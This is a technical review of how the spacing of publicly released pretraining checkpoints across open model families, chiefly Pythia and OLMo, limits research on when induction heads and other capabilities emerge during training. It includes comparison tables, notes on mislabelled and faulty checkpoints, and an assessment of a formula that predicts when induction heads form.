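# How the spacing of released pretraining checkpoints limits the study of how capabilities emerge

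## What checkpoints are and how they are used to study emergence

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the long first stage of training. In this stage it processes hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, while an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it assigns a higher probability to the actual next token. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Researchers can measure successive checkpoints from one training run to follow the model's abilities, and the internal structures behind them, as they appear. Emergence here means this appearance during training, though the word is also commonly used for abilities that appear as developers build larger models.

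### Steps, tokens and saved copies

In each training step, the model processes one batch of text and the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) makes one update. The number of tokens seen is the number of steps times the number of tokens per batch. The standard models for this kind of research are the Pythia suite from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, used batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens for every model size, which makes 2,097,152 tokens per step. Step 1000 therefore comes after about 2.1 billion tokens, and the last step, 143,000, after about 300 billion. Other developers use other batch sizes, so a step number is of little use without the number of tokens per step.

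The weights are enough to run a model and study it. Resuming its training also requires the optimizer state, which includes running averages of past updates for every weight. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that in a common setup, the weights take 2 bytes per parameter, while the optimizer state and a high-precision copy of the weights together take another 12. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) likewise finds that optimizer state makes up most of a checkpoint's size. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* lists a full checkpoint of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, at 2.3 terabytes and the weights alone at 329 gigabytes.

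Developers save checkpoints mainly so that they can resume training after a crash. Meta's training of Llama 3 was interrupted 466 times in one 54-day period, and 419 of those interruptions were unexpected, according to Han and colleagues. Because training resumes from the latest intact checkpoint, older ones soon lose their value to developers. Researchers studying emergence want those older checkpoints, but few are released publicly. *LLM360* (2023) observed that many recent models came with only their final weights. Biderman and colleagues compared model suites by the number of checkpoints for the model that had the fewest. They found one for GPT-2, two for OPT, eight for BLOOM and 154 for Pythia. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) still calls the shortage a major challenge. Size is probably part of the reason, since 154 checkpoints of a model as large as BLOOM would fill about 50 terabytes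 with weights alone.

A checkpoint from the middle of a run also differs from a finished model trained on the same amount of data. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained from start to finish on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at those token counts from a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints consistently did worse, both on standard tasks and on mathematical reasoning. The likely reason is that developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, towards the end of a run, and the checkpoints were saved before that final stretch. Researchers can therefore use checkpoints to study the course of one long run, but not to reliably infer what a shorter run would have produced.

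How a developer spaces the checkpoints decides which parts of that course are open to study. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps and there is room for ten checkpoints besides the untrained model at step 0. Linear spacing keeps the number of steps between checkpoints constant: 100, 200, 300 and so on to 1,000. Logarithmic spacing keeps their ratio constant: 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to 512. If something changes at step 20, the linear schedule can only place it somewhere in the first 100 steps, while the logarithmic one places it between steps 16 and 32. If something changes at step 750, the linear schedule places it between 700 and 800, and the logarithmic one has nothing after 512. (Pythia combines the two, logarithmic at the start and linear from step 1000.)

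The released grid of a training run is the set of checkpoints its developer has published. Studies often measure far fewer, and the checkpoints a study measures form its sampled grid. For example, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 checkpoints per model, taken from up to the first trillion tokens of training. If they were spread evenly over the full trillion, they would be 50 billion tokens apart, but the paper gives a granularity of roughly 20 billion.

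### Attention heads and the circuit for repetition

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. For each position, a head assigns attention weights to that position and the ones before it. These weights add up to one and determine how much information the head takes from each position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on model internals, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, meaning a set of components and the connections between them that jointly contribute to a behaviour.

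The circuit that comes up most often in work on emergence is a small one, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed through training. Take a text that contains the tokens A B, then other material, then A again:

A B ... A

When a text contains token A followed by token B, and A later appears again, B is a good guess for the next token, whatever A and B are. Two attention heads in different layers produce that guess. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, which copies the identity of A into the position of B. In a later layer, an induction head attends from the second A to the position of B, which now carries the information "preceded by A", and raises the probability of B as the next token. An ordinary one-layer model cannot do this. A head computes its attention from what is stored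 at the two positions involved, and the position of B doesn't store the identity of the token before it until an earlier head has copied it there.

When the text holds no earlier A, the induction head has nothing to match, but its attention weights must still add up to one. Many heads then put most of the weight on the first token. This is called an attention sink when a head does it regardless of the text. In a replication note that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes how his team replaced the attention of an induction head in a two-layer model with a crude rule that combined this first-token default with attention to exact matches. The rule recovered about 65% of the loss difference caused by removing the head.

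### What researchers measure at each checkpoint

The cheapest measurements are scores computed from attention patterns. For induction heads the usual one is the prefix-matching score. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, compute it by feeding the model a sequence $x$ of random tokens, normally 50, twice in a row. The score of head $h$ in layer $l$ is

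$$\mathrm{PS}(h,l)=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=|x|+1}^{2|x|}\alpha^{(h,l)}\left(x_i,\;x_{i-(|x|-1)}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention weight from the first token in the brackets to the second. With 50 tokens, position 51 repeats the token at position 1, so the formula takes the attention from position 51 to position 2, then from 52 to 3, and so on through the second copy, and averages the results. A head that always puts all its attention on the token after the previous occurrence scores 1. The tokens are random so that a memorised stock of common word pairs is of no help.

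The prefix matching score measures where a head attends, but not what the head does there. Olsson and colleagues therefore also require copying, which means the head's output must raise the model's score for the token it attends to. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads scored well on prefix matching but had negative copying scores, so they were not induction heads.

Interventions test whether a component matters. In an ablation, the researcher sets the output of one head to zero, runs the model again and records how much worse its predictions become. Activation patching is less disruptive because it replaces activations (the intermediate values of the computation) with those from another input instead of deleting them. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, use the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store,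 John gave a drink to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". They also run a corrupted version in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John". They then run the original sentence again, but replace all activations outside the suspected circuit with those from the corrupted version. If the model still ranks "Mary" above "John", the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. They required the circuit to reach 80% of the whole model's performance.

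Interventions take a lot of compute, and the amount multiplies with the number of checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations on their small models but none on their large ones.

A linear probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, which a researcher trains on the activations of one layer to predict some property of the text, such as the part of speech of a word. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in that layer, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may encode the same property along different directions at different checkpoints, so a probe trained at one checkpoint performs worse at another. A drop in the probe's score may then mean only that the encoding has changed direction. Training a new probe at every checkpoint avoids this mistake.

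### Induction heads in 2022

Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic popularised this approach with an analysis of 34 transformers over the course of their training. They wanted to explain in-context learning, which they measured as the difference between a model's loss (its prediction error) on the 500th token of a text and its loss on the 50th. A larger difference means the model gains more from having more preceding text.

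They expected a gradual improvement but found a jump. Early in training, the gap was below 0.15 nats (the unit of the loss). In both small and large models, it rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. The paper also gives the window for small models as 1 to 3 billion tokens. In the same window, the prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply, and the otherwise smooth loss curve showed a visible bump. Single-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed none of these three changes.

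Coincidence in time is weak evidence of cause, and the paper gives another possible explanation: the models may have been learning at that point to combine layers in general, with induction heads as only one result. When the team ablated induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. The team also changed the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key, the vector that other positions match against, with the key of the token before it. This "smeared key" does the work of the previous-token head inside a single layer. With this change, one-layer models made the jump for the first time, and two-layer models made it earlier. These results are strong evidence of cause in small models, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) adds to it. In a model simple enough to describe with 19 quantities, the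 three that make up an induction head drove the fall in loss, and training only those three followed much the same course.

The evidence is weaker for large models because their checkpoints are farther apart. The team saved the small models every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, so some 40 checkpoints fall between 1 and 3 billion tokens. The large models had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each for the whole of training, mostly at doubling intervals. Where the batch size stayed constant, consecutive checkpoints fell at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies between 2.5 and 5 billion. The paper acknowledges that it is less surprising for events to coincide when checkpoints are this far apart. Researchers have since also disputed how broadly the conclusion applies. Aoyama and colleagues cite work that credits a different set of heads with learning a task from a few examples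 in the prompt, which is what many people mean by in-context learning.

Researchers could not have learned most of this from a finished model alone. Ablating a head at the end of training shows that the model needs it then, but not whether the head's formation produced the ability. The final model also doesn't preserve how it worked earlier in training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) cut the direct path from the first-layer heads of a small model to its output. At the end of training, this reduced accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. The same cut at earlier checkpoints harmed performance, so those heads had once contributed directly to the predictions but later stopped. Tigges and colleagues similarly found that in Pythia, different heads took over the same job during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Checkpoints also show the order in which changes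 happen. Aoyama and colleagues report that prefix-matching scores always jump before the model becomes good at completing repeated sequences, which makes the score a precursor, an internal signal that rises before the capability it supports.

### The need for checkpoints on both sides

Each of these findings depends on where the checkpoints lie. To show that a structure formed during some stretch of training, a researcher needs one checkpoint from before, where the structure is absent, and one from after, where it is present. The farther apart the two are, the less precisely the researcher can date the change and the harder it is to tell whether it was sudden or gradual. If the structure is already present at the earliest released checkpoint after step 0, it formed during a stretch of training that nobody outside the developer can inspect. Observing a transient stage, one that appears and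 is gone by the end of training, directly also requires a checkpoint from within that stage. Researchers may have to exclude whole model families because they lack the necessary checkpoints. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) needed models from before and after the abrupt change in their attention heads, and left out BLOOM because its public checkpoints probably all come after that change.

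## Comparing the release schedules of open model families

Researchers usually look for induction heads in the first few billion tokens of training, but few open model families have checkpoints from that period. Pythia and its offshoot PolyPythias have them, as do a set of GPT-2 models from Stanford University and one size of OLMo 2, a family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In most other families, the first checkpoint falls between 2 and 94 billion tokens.

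In the table, M stands for million and B for billion. The first saved point excludes the untrained model at step 0. Where a developer publishes only end-of-run totals, tokens per step is the total number of tokens divided by the total number of steps. A question mark means the figure is unconfirmed.

| Family and size | Tokens per step | First saved point | Spacing and number | Step 0 released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
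| Pythia, 14M to 12B | 2.1M | step 1 (2.1M tokens) | doubling to step 512, then every 1,000 steps (2.1B tokens); 154 per model | yes |
| PolyPythias, 14M to 410M | 2.1M | step 1 (2.1M) | same as Pythia, for each of 45 new runs | yes |
| Stanford GPT-2, 124M and 355M | 0.52M | step 10 or earlier (5M) | at most 50 steps apart up to step 200; 600 per run | yes |
| OLMo 1 7B, February 2024 | about 4M | step 1,000 (4B) | every 1,000 steps (4B) | ? |
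| OLMo 1 1B, July 2024 | 2.1M | step 1,000 (2.1B) | every 1,000 steps (2.1B) | no |
| OLMoE, 7B with 1B active | 4.2M | step 5,000 (21B) | at most 5,000 steps (21B) at first | no |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2.1M | step 10,000 (21B) | every 10,000 steps (21B), at least early on | yes |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.2M | step 150 (0.6B) | irregular to step 1,000, then every 1,000 steps (4.2B) | probably not |
| OLMo 2 13B | 8.4M | ? | every 1,000 steps (8.4B), according to Ai2 | ? |
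| Olmo 3 7B | 4.2M | step 1,000 (4.2B) | 1,000 steps (4.2B) at both ends of the first stage | yes |
| LLM360 Amber, 7B | ? | ? | 360, numbered by index | ? |
| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 2M | step 5,000 (10B) | ? | no |
| SmolLM3, 3B | 2.4M | step 40,000 (94B) | every 40,000 steps (94B) | ? |

### Pythia, PolyPythias and the Stanford GPT-2 runs

The model card for EleutherAI's *pythia 70m* lists 154 checkpoints per model: step 0, ten at the powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and 143 at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Eleven of them fall after step 0 and before 3 billion tokens. From step 1,000 on, checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart. This gap is small relative to the full run of 300 billion tokens, but it leaves only one checkpoint, step 2,000, in the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*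 (2025) reports that the public checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000 were too coarse to show this development in detail, and instead uses a rerun of the 14M model with more closely spaced checkpoints.

The switch from logarithmic to linear spacing also restricts methods that need equal intervals. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, tested how well a model's last five weight changes between checkpoints predict where the weights go over the next five intervals. They used only the evenly spaced part of Pythia's grid and could not make a prediction before step 7,000, almost 15 billion tokens into the run.

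A single run can't show whether a structure formed at a certain step by chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds nine runs for each of five Pythia sizes. Each run follows Pythia's checkpoint schedule but has its own random seed, which determines the initial weights and the composition of the batches. Together, the new runs provide about 7,000 checkpoints. EleutherAI's model card for *pythia 160m seed1* lists the same 154 steps as Pythia. The largest model in the set has 410 million parameters, because the team had limited compute and chose more seeds and checkpoints over larger models.

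Other groups have also repeated training runs but released less. In their comparison, van der Wal and colleagues mention MultiBERTs, a set of 25 runs of an older type of model that fills gaps in text. Only five of those runs have intermediate checkpoints, and the description does not make clear whether there are 28 in total or 28 per run. Another team trained ten 7B Llama 2-type models and analysed 21 checkpoints, none of which are public.

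In 2021, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models trained five GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters and five with 355 million. According to van der Wal and colleagues, each run has 600 checkpoints, about four times as many as a Pythia run. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, report instead that only the small models come with intermediate checkpoints. Because of this conflict, it is worth checking the repositories before planning to use the larger models.

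For the small models, Shirin Abkenar and colleagues used checkpoints at steps 0, 10, 50, 100, 150, 200, 500 and 1,000, then at wider intervals up to step 400,000. They report 209 billion tokens for the whole run, or about 0.52 million per step, so step 10 comes after about 5 million tokens and step 1,000 after about 520 million. By 50 million tokens, these checkpoints are closer together than Pythia's.

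To continue training from a checkpoint exactly as the developer did, researchers need both the optimizer state and the original data order. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* contains optimizer states for all 154 checkpoints of the 1B model, and all Pythia models were trained on the same public data in the same order. For PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues released a separate shuffled dataset for each seed. They needed separate datasets because the training code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so changing the seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order. Ai2 publishes the data files and training configurations for OLMo 2. It is unconfirmed whether all intermediate checkpoints for OLMo 2 and the remaining families in the table include optimizer states.

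### The OLMo families

"OLMo 7B" can mean several different training runs. Ai2's *OLMo Release notes* (2024) list four 7B variants and a 1B model in February 2024, another 7B in April, and a new 1B and 7B in July. Ai2 renamed the April model, which was first called OLMo 1.7. Data, context length and training stages changed between releases, so the checkpoint schedule for one release may not apply to the next.

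Aoyama and colleagues describe OLMo as having a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, starting at 4 billion tokens, which fits the original 7B model. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, used the 1B model of July 2024, which reaches step 1,000 after only 2 billion tokens because its batches are half as large. Xu also studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 1 billion of its 7 billion weights for each token. Its first checkpoint is at step 5,000, or about 21 billion tokens. Xu points out that the plots for these models begin at the first checkpoint Ai2 published and don't show earlier training.

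Schedules can differ a lot within a family, as they do in OLMo 2. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses revisions (named versions of the files in a repository) of the 7B model at steps 150, 600, 700, 850, 900 and 1,000, and then at multiples of 1,000. Step 150 comes after about 0.6 billion tokens. The paper's list for Pythia begins with step 0 but its list for OLMo 2 does not, so the untrained 7B model was probably not released.

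The main repository for the 1B model on Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models, appears to have fewer checkpoints than Ai2 describes. Ai2's *OLMo*, the code repository for the family, states that checkpoints are available at least every 1,000 steps for all OLMo 2 sizes. But Ai2 later retrained the beginning of the 1B run with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and its *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* lists only four steps that the old and new repositories share: 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. If the old one also had a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, they would share many more. The original 1B run's first checkpoint after step 0 is therefore at 21 billion tokens, 33 times as far into training as the 7B run's first checkpoint. Ai2 also offers checkpoints in its own training format, which may be more complete.

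Even where all sizes have a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the number of training tokens between checkpoints differs by size. Ai2's final step and token counts for each run imply about 2.1 million tokens per step for the 1B model, 4.2 million for the 7B and 8.4 million for the 13B. A thousand steps of the 13B model therefore cover as much text as 4,000 steps of the 1B model.

Early coverage got worse with Olmo 3, released in 2025. He and colleagues found no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000 in its first training stage. This gap also limited Shirin Abkenar and colleagues' study of when models learn the forms of words. In Pythia, the probability of the correct forms began to rise before 100 million tokens. They couldn't look for this rise in Olmo 3 because its first saved checkpoint comes at about 4.2 billion tokens.

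### Suites that start late, save rarely or lack step numbers

He and colleagues also explain why they passed over other public suites. They wanted to follow the readout, the matrix that turns a model's last internal state into a score for every possible next token. For this they needed a tokenizer that stays the same throughout training, access to the readout weights, and enough checkpoints around step 1,000. They chose Pythia and OLMo 2 7B and rejected nine others:

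| Suite | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, April 2024 | fewer checkpoints before step 1,000 than OLMo 2 |
| Olmo 3 | none between steps 0 and 1,000 in the first stage |
| LLM360 Amber | index numbers in place of training steps |
| LLM360 Crystal | separate revisions for each training phase, custom loading code, and a mixture of code and other data |
| Cerebras-GPT | no documented schedule for early steps; some variants need custom loading code |
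| OpenLLaMA previews | few checkpoints, all after step 1,000 (from step 2,500 for the 3B model) |
| TinyLlama | first intermediate checkpoint at step 5,000, or 10 billion tokens |
| SmolLM3 | one checkpoint every 40,000 steps, or about 94.4 billion tokens |
| Tri family, from Trillion Labs | coarse intervals, and multilingual data that would need new control experiments |

Of the model families with a known checkpoint interval, SmolLM3 has by far the widest, at 94.4 billion tokens. At that spacing, Pythia's entire training run would have produced three checkpoints.

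These reasons are specific to one study. Six of the nine suites fell short on checkpoint timing, but Amber, Crystal and Cerebras-GPT failed on documentation, loading or data, and a researcher with other needs might accept them. Amber has 360 checkpoints, more than twice as many as a Pythia model. It trained on about 1.26 trillion tokens, so its checkpoints are about 3.5 billion tokens apart if they are evenly spaced. That spacing is too coarse for watching induction heads form but adequate for studying slower changes.

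The requirement for good coverage around step 1,000 also comes from Pythia, where He and colleagues found that the readout reorganises most between steps 512 and about 1,600. In OLMo 2 7B, the strongest change came between steps 9,000 and 28,000, although it was not clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12). If Olmo 3 changes as late as its predecessor, its missing early checkpoints would have mattered less than the team assumed, though the team could not have known this when it chose its models.

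The checkpoint schedules of three more families need checking before anyone plans a study around them. *Learning is Forgetting* analyzes SmolLM2's intermediate checkpoints, but their spacing is unconfirmed. Apertus, a multilingual model from Swiss research institutions, reportedly has a checkpoint about every 210 billion tokens, which would be coarser spacing than SmolLM3's. There isn't even an approximate figure for K2-Horizon.

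### Is Pythia the only family that starts early enough?

Aoyama and colleagues used Pythia for part of their work on induction heads because they considered it the only available family with early enough checkpoints. They cited earlier findings that induction heads form between 64 million and 3 billion tokens into training. They gave OLMo as an example of a family that starts too late, since its first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, probably comes after induction heads have formed.

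This is wrong as a general statement. The small Stanford GPT-2 models have at least seven checkpoints before 3 billion tokens, not counting step 0. They would have suited the study fairly well, because Aoyama and colleagues themselves trained GPT-2 models of 125 and 350 million parameters. They would still have had to train their own models for their experiment with different batch and context sizes.

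OLMo 2 7B is a second exception. Its only checkpoints before 3 billion tokens are at about 0.6, 2.5 and 2.9 billion. It has five checkpoints between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, where Pythia has one, so it is the better choice for studying a change in that range. It is much worse than Pythia for studying earlier changes, because it has only one checkpoint in the first 2.5 billion tokens.

The judgement about the original OLMo is also uncertain. A first checkpoint at 4 billion tokens is too late only if induction heads have already formed by then, and models differ in when they form. In the OLMo 1B model of July 2024, Xu found no induction heads at the checkpoints for 2 and 10 billion tokens, and first found them at 23 billion. Weaker induction heads may have existed earlier, because Xu counted only heads that gave the right token more than 50 times the attention it would get from an even spread.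 Still, the result makes it unsafe to dismiss a model family because its first checkpoint comes after 3 billion tokens.

Pythia does have by far the best coverage of early training among models with more than 355 million parameters, and it uses the same checkpoint schedule at every size up to 12 billion. No other family in the table allows researchers to compare the first billion tokens of training across large and small models.

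### Labels and files that can mislead

Ai2 names each OLMo 2 revision by its stage, step and number of tokens, as in "stage1-step140000-tokens294B". The quickest way to find out which checkpoints were released is to run the short script in Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B*, which lists all revisions in the repository. The token counts in the names are in whole billions, but Ai2 has not rounded them consistently. If every step had 2,097,152 tokens, the last first-stage checkpoint of the 1B model comes after 4,000.02 billion tokens, but it is labeled 4,001. OLMoE's step 5,000 comes after 20.97 billion tokens and is labeled 20.

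Rounding the token counts in checkpoint labels to whole billions makes no difference late in training, but early on it can give two checkpoints the same count. Steps 600 and 700 of OLMo 2 7B, for example, lie at 2.52 and 2.94 billion tokens, which become the same number whether rounded up, down or to the nearest billion. The same is true of steps 850 and 900. Plots of early checkpoints are therefore more accurate if they use the step multiplied by the tokens per step instead of the label.

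That multiplication doesn't always match the published total. OLMoE's final step, 1,223,842, should correspond to about 5,133 billion tokens at the batch size that fits its earlier checkpoints, but the published total is 5,117 billion. Published conversions can also contain errors. Xu lists Pythia's step 8 at 8.4 million tokens and step 64 at 67 million, both half the correct number, though the later steps in the same list are right.

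OLMo 2 has a second stage of training on higher-quality data, in which the step count starts over, so the 1B model has two different checkpoints called step 10,000. The revision called "main" also differs between families. For Pythia, it is identical to step 143,000. For OLMo 2 7B, Ai2 made it by averaging the final weights of three second-stage runs, so the model was never in this state during training. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues list "main" directly after the last first-stage step of OLMo 2 7B. A curve through both points includes the effects of the second stage and of averaging.

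Amber's checkpoints are labeled ckpt_000 to ckpt_359, with no step or token counts. Without further documentation, readers cannot tell whether ckpt_000 is the untrained model or the first checkpoint saved after training began.

In the first version of the Pythia suite, which Biderman and colleagues later replaced, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches of about 4 million tokens and trained for 71,500 steps. The team doubled the step numbers in these models' checkpoint labels to make them comparable with the other sizes, so "step1000" is step 500. This version also lacked the current version's dense early checkpoints. Studies that used it can therefore disagree with later ones about when something formed, even when both name the same model and step. In the current version, the 6.9B and 12B models started from a different type of initialisation than the other sizes because their configuration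 files omitted a value. This complicates comparisons between model sizes, especially at the earliest checkpoints.

A checkpoint on the official list may also be missing. A user named yumpus reported in *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing* that the weights for step 51,000 of Pythia 12B were missing. A follow-up comment listed ten revisions of that model with missing weights, all between steps 5,000 and 59,000, along with step 116,000 of Pythia 1B. It also listed the final step of nine models, but those weights are still available if "main" holds the same ones. A maintainer replied that the 12B files were back and that the 1B file would follow.

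The Pythia 1B checkpoint from step 116,000 is now available, but something is wrong with it. He and colleagues decoded internal states from one Pythia 1B checkpoint with the readout of another. States from step 47,000 gave a loss of 2.50 nats with the readout from step 102,000, 5.55 with the one from step 116,000, and 2.95 with the one from step 130,000. The loss spiked at the same readout for states from the end of training, but Pythia 160M showed no such spike.

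The team didn't trace the cause. The same file had been missing, so the replacement may have come from a different training run. Such a model could work normally by itself but not match the neighbouring checkpoints, so an ordinary benchmark might not reveal the problem.

Comparing weights across checkpoints would reveal the faulty file at step 116,000 of Pythia 1B. He and colleagues estimated the readout at eight checkpoints from the ones around them, and only the estimates for steps 113,000 and 123,000, on either side of the faulty file, went wrong. This check needs no text and little compute, and it is worth running on every sampled checkpoint. Until someone replaces the file, a sudden change that appears only at step 116,000 is not evidence of a transient stage.

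Intact checkpoint files can also produce invalid results if the researcher loads them at too low a precision. Xu had to run the early checkpoints of Pythia 1B in 32-bit precision because some attention values in a nearly untrained model are too small for the usual 16-bit format, which made the scores computed from them undefined.

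## Estimating when a structure will form

Whether a release schedule starts early enough depends on when the structure being studied forms. For induction heads, a formula estimates this from the number of sequences per batch and the number of tokens per sequence (the context size). Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula mostly to models they trained themselves. In the two public families that allow a check, induction appeared later than the formula predicts, slightly later in Pythia and much later in the first OLMo.

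### The formula and the models behind it

With $B$ sequences per batch and $C$ tokens of context, the number of tokens at which induction heads begin to form is

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

One step processes $BC$ tokens, so dividing by $BC$ gives the number of steps:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

For Pythia, $B$ is 1,024 and $C$ is 2,048. The constant $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000, $1024^{0.63}$ is about 78.8 and $2048^{0.38}$ is about 18.1. Their product is 0.82 billion tokens, which Pythia reaches near step 391. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%, because each step uses twice as much text. Doubling the context cuts the steps by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%.

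Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of English web text, with batches of 4 to 512 sequences and contexts of 4 to 2,048 tokens. They saved 30 checkpoints per model, at most 1 million tokens apart for the first 10 million tokens, 10 million apart up to 100 million, and 100 million apart after that. For each model, they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head over training and fitted three straight segments to it, for a flat start, a steep rise and a plateau. They defined the emergence point as where the first segment meets the second, which is the start of the rise and therefore earlier than a formation time defined by a threshold.

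The formula was fitted to 35 models, 29 trained for the study and six from Pythia. Model size made no detectable difference (p = 0.97), so the formula omits it. But the only models above 350 million parameters are from Pythia, and these all share one batch size and one context size. The Pythia models also can't serve as an independent test of the formula, because its coefficients were fitted partly to them.

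The correlation between predicted and observed token counts (r = .986) overstates the formula's precision. Both counts include the factor $BC$, which varies about 4,000-fold across the models, so they would correlate strongly even if the predicted step numbers were mediocre. Cross-validation is a better guide. When fitted to 28 models and used to predict the step for the other seven, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance.

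The team also trained six configurations from three random seeds each. Results varied little between seeds, with standard deviations between about 2% and 16%, but the formula missed some of the averages by more than that. For batches of 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it predicts step 1,820, while the three runs averaged about step 2,870. The formula can therefore be off by a factor of 1.6 even within the range of the fit. For Pythia, an error of that size means the structure could form anywhere from 0.5 to 1.3 billion tokens into training.

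The errors may be larger for big batches. Aoyama and colleagues observed that the emergence point hardly moves once batches exceed 128 sequences. With a context of 1,024 tokens, induction heads emerged near step 970 at a batch size of 128 and near step 813 at 512. This is a 16% reduction, but the formula predicts 40%. If the number of steps before emergence stops falling as batches keep growing, the formula predicts emergence too early for most large models.

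The formula also has no term for the learning rate, the vocabulary or the training data. According to the paper, vocabulary size should matter. The paper's experiments with data suggest that the share of texts containing repeated word pairs affects how steeply the score rises but not when the rise starts. Induction heads didn't form at all when there was too little repetition or when contexts were 16 tokens or shorter.

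### Setting the estimate against the first saved point

The formula needs the batch size in sequences, which developers do not always state. For the first OLMo release, Ai2 gives 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens for both the 1B and the 7B model. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B* gives a context of 4,096 tokens for all OLMo 2 sizes. Dividing the tokens per step implied by Ai2's totals by this context length gives 512 sequences per batch for the 1B model and 1,024 for the 7B. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens for its 7B model.

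| Model | B | C | Estimated start of induction | Nearest checkpoints before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1,024 | 2,048 | 0.82B tokens, step 391 | step 256 (0.54B), step 512 (1.07B) |
| OLMo 1 1B and 7B, February 2024 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 1.27B, step 302 | none known, step 1,000 (4.2B) |
| OLMo 2 1B | 512 | 4,096 | 0.69B, step 329 | step 0, step 10,000 (21B) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1,024 | 4,096 | 1.07B, step 254 | step 150 (0.63B), step 600 (2.5B) |
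| Olmo 3 7B | 512 | 8,192 | 0.90B, step 214 | step 0, step 1,000 (4.2B) |

By this estimate, only Pythia and OLMo 2 7B have a partly trained checkpoint from before induction heads emerge. The other three models' checkpoints start too late, and OLMo 2 1B's first one comes at 30 times the estimated token count. Ai2 later reran the 1B model's early training and saved a first checkpoint at 2.1 billion tokens, which is still three times the estimate.

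Only the Pythia row lies within the range of the fit. OLMo 1 has larger batches than any of the 35 models, and OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 have longer contexts. Aoyama and colleagues note that a larger context may have delayed induction heads in some of their runs, whereas under the formula a larger context means they form in fewer steps.

### Checking the estimate on public checkpoints

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) measured induction in checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo 1 and OLMo 2. The main measure is the copy advantage, which is how much better a model predicts a sequence of random tokens when the sequence repeats. Induction counts as present once the copy advantage reaches 2 nats. An earlier rule set the threshold at half of each run's maximum, but a late outlier in one Pythia run made that rule unusable. A fixed threshold also works better for models that later lose the ability.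 In Pythia 70M, the best head's prefix-matching score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

The Pythia part covers five suites, with models of 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, some of them trained on deduplicated data. In all five, induction appeared between the same two checkpoints, step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) and step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens). Between these checkpoints, the copy advantage rose from 0.022 to 9.7 nats and the best induction score rose from 0.019 to 0.93.

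The formula gives step 391 as the onset of induction, but induction is still absent at the step 512 checkpoint. Differing definitions of onset do not explain this, because the score at step 512 is 0.019, which is practically zero rather than a partial rise that falls short of Howe's threshold. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted their formula to the accuracy with which models complete repeated sequences, and that version gives step 451 for Pythia, still before step 512.

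The estimate for Pythia is therefore too early by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6. The lower part of that range is within the formula's usual error. The levelling-off at large batches would also explain the difference. If induction heads need around 800 steps however large the batch, they would emerge in Pythia at about 1.7 billion tokens. So the Pythia results do not refute the formula, but they suggest that induction heads form later than the estimated 0.82 billion tokens.

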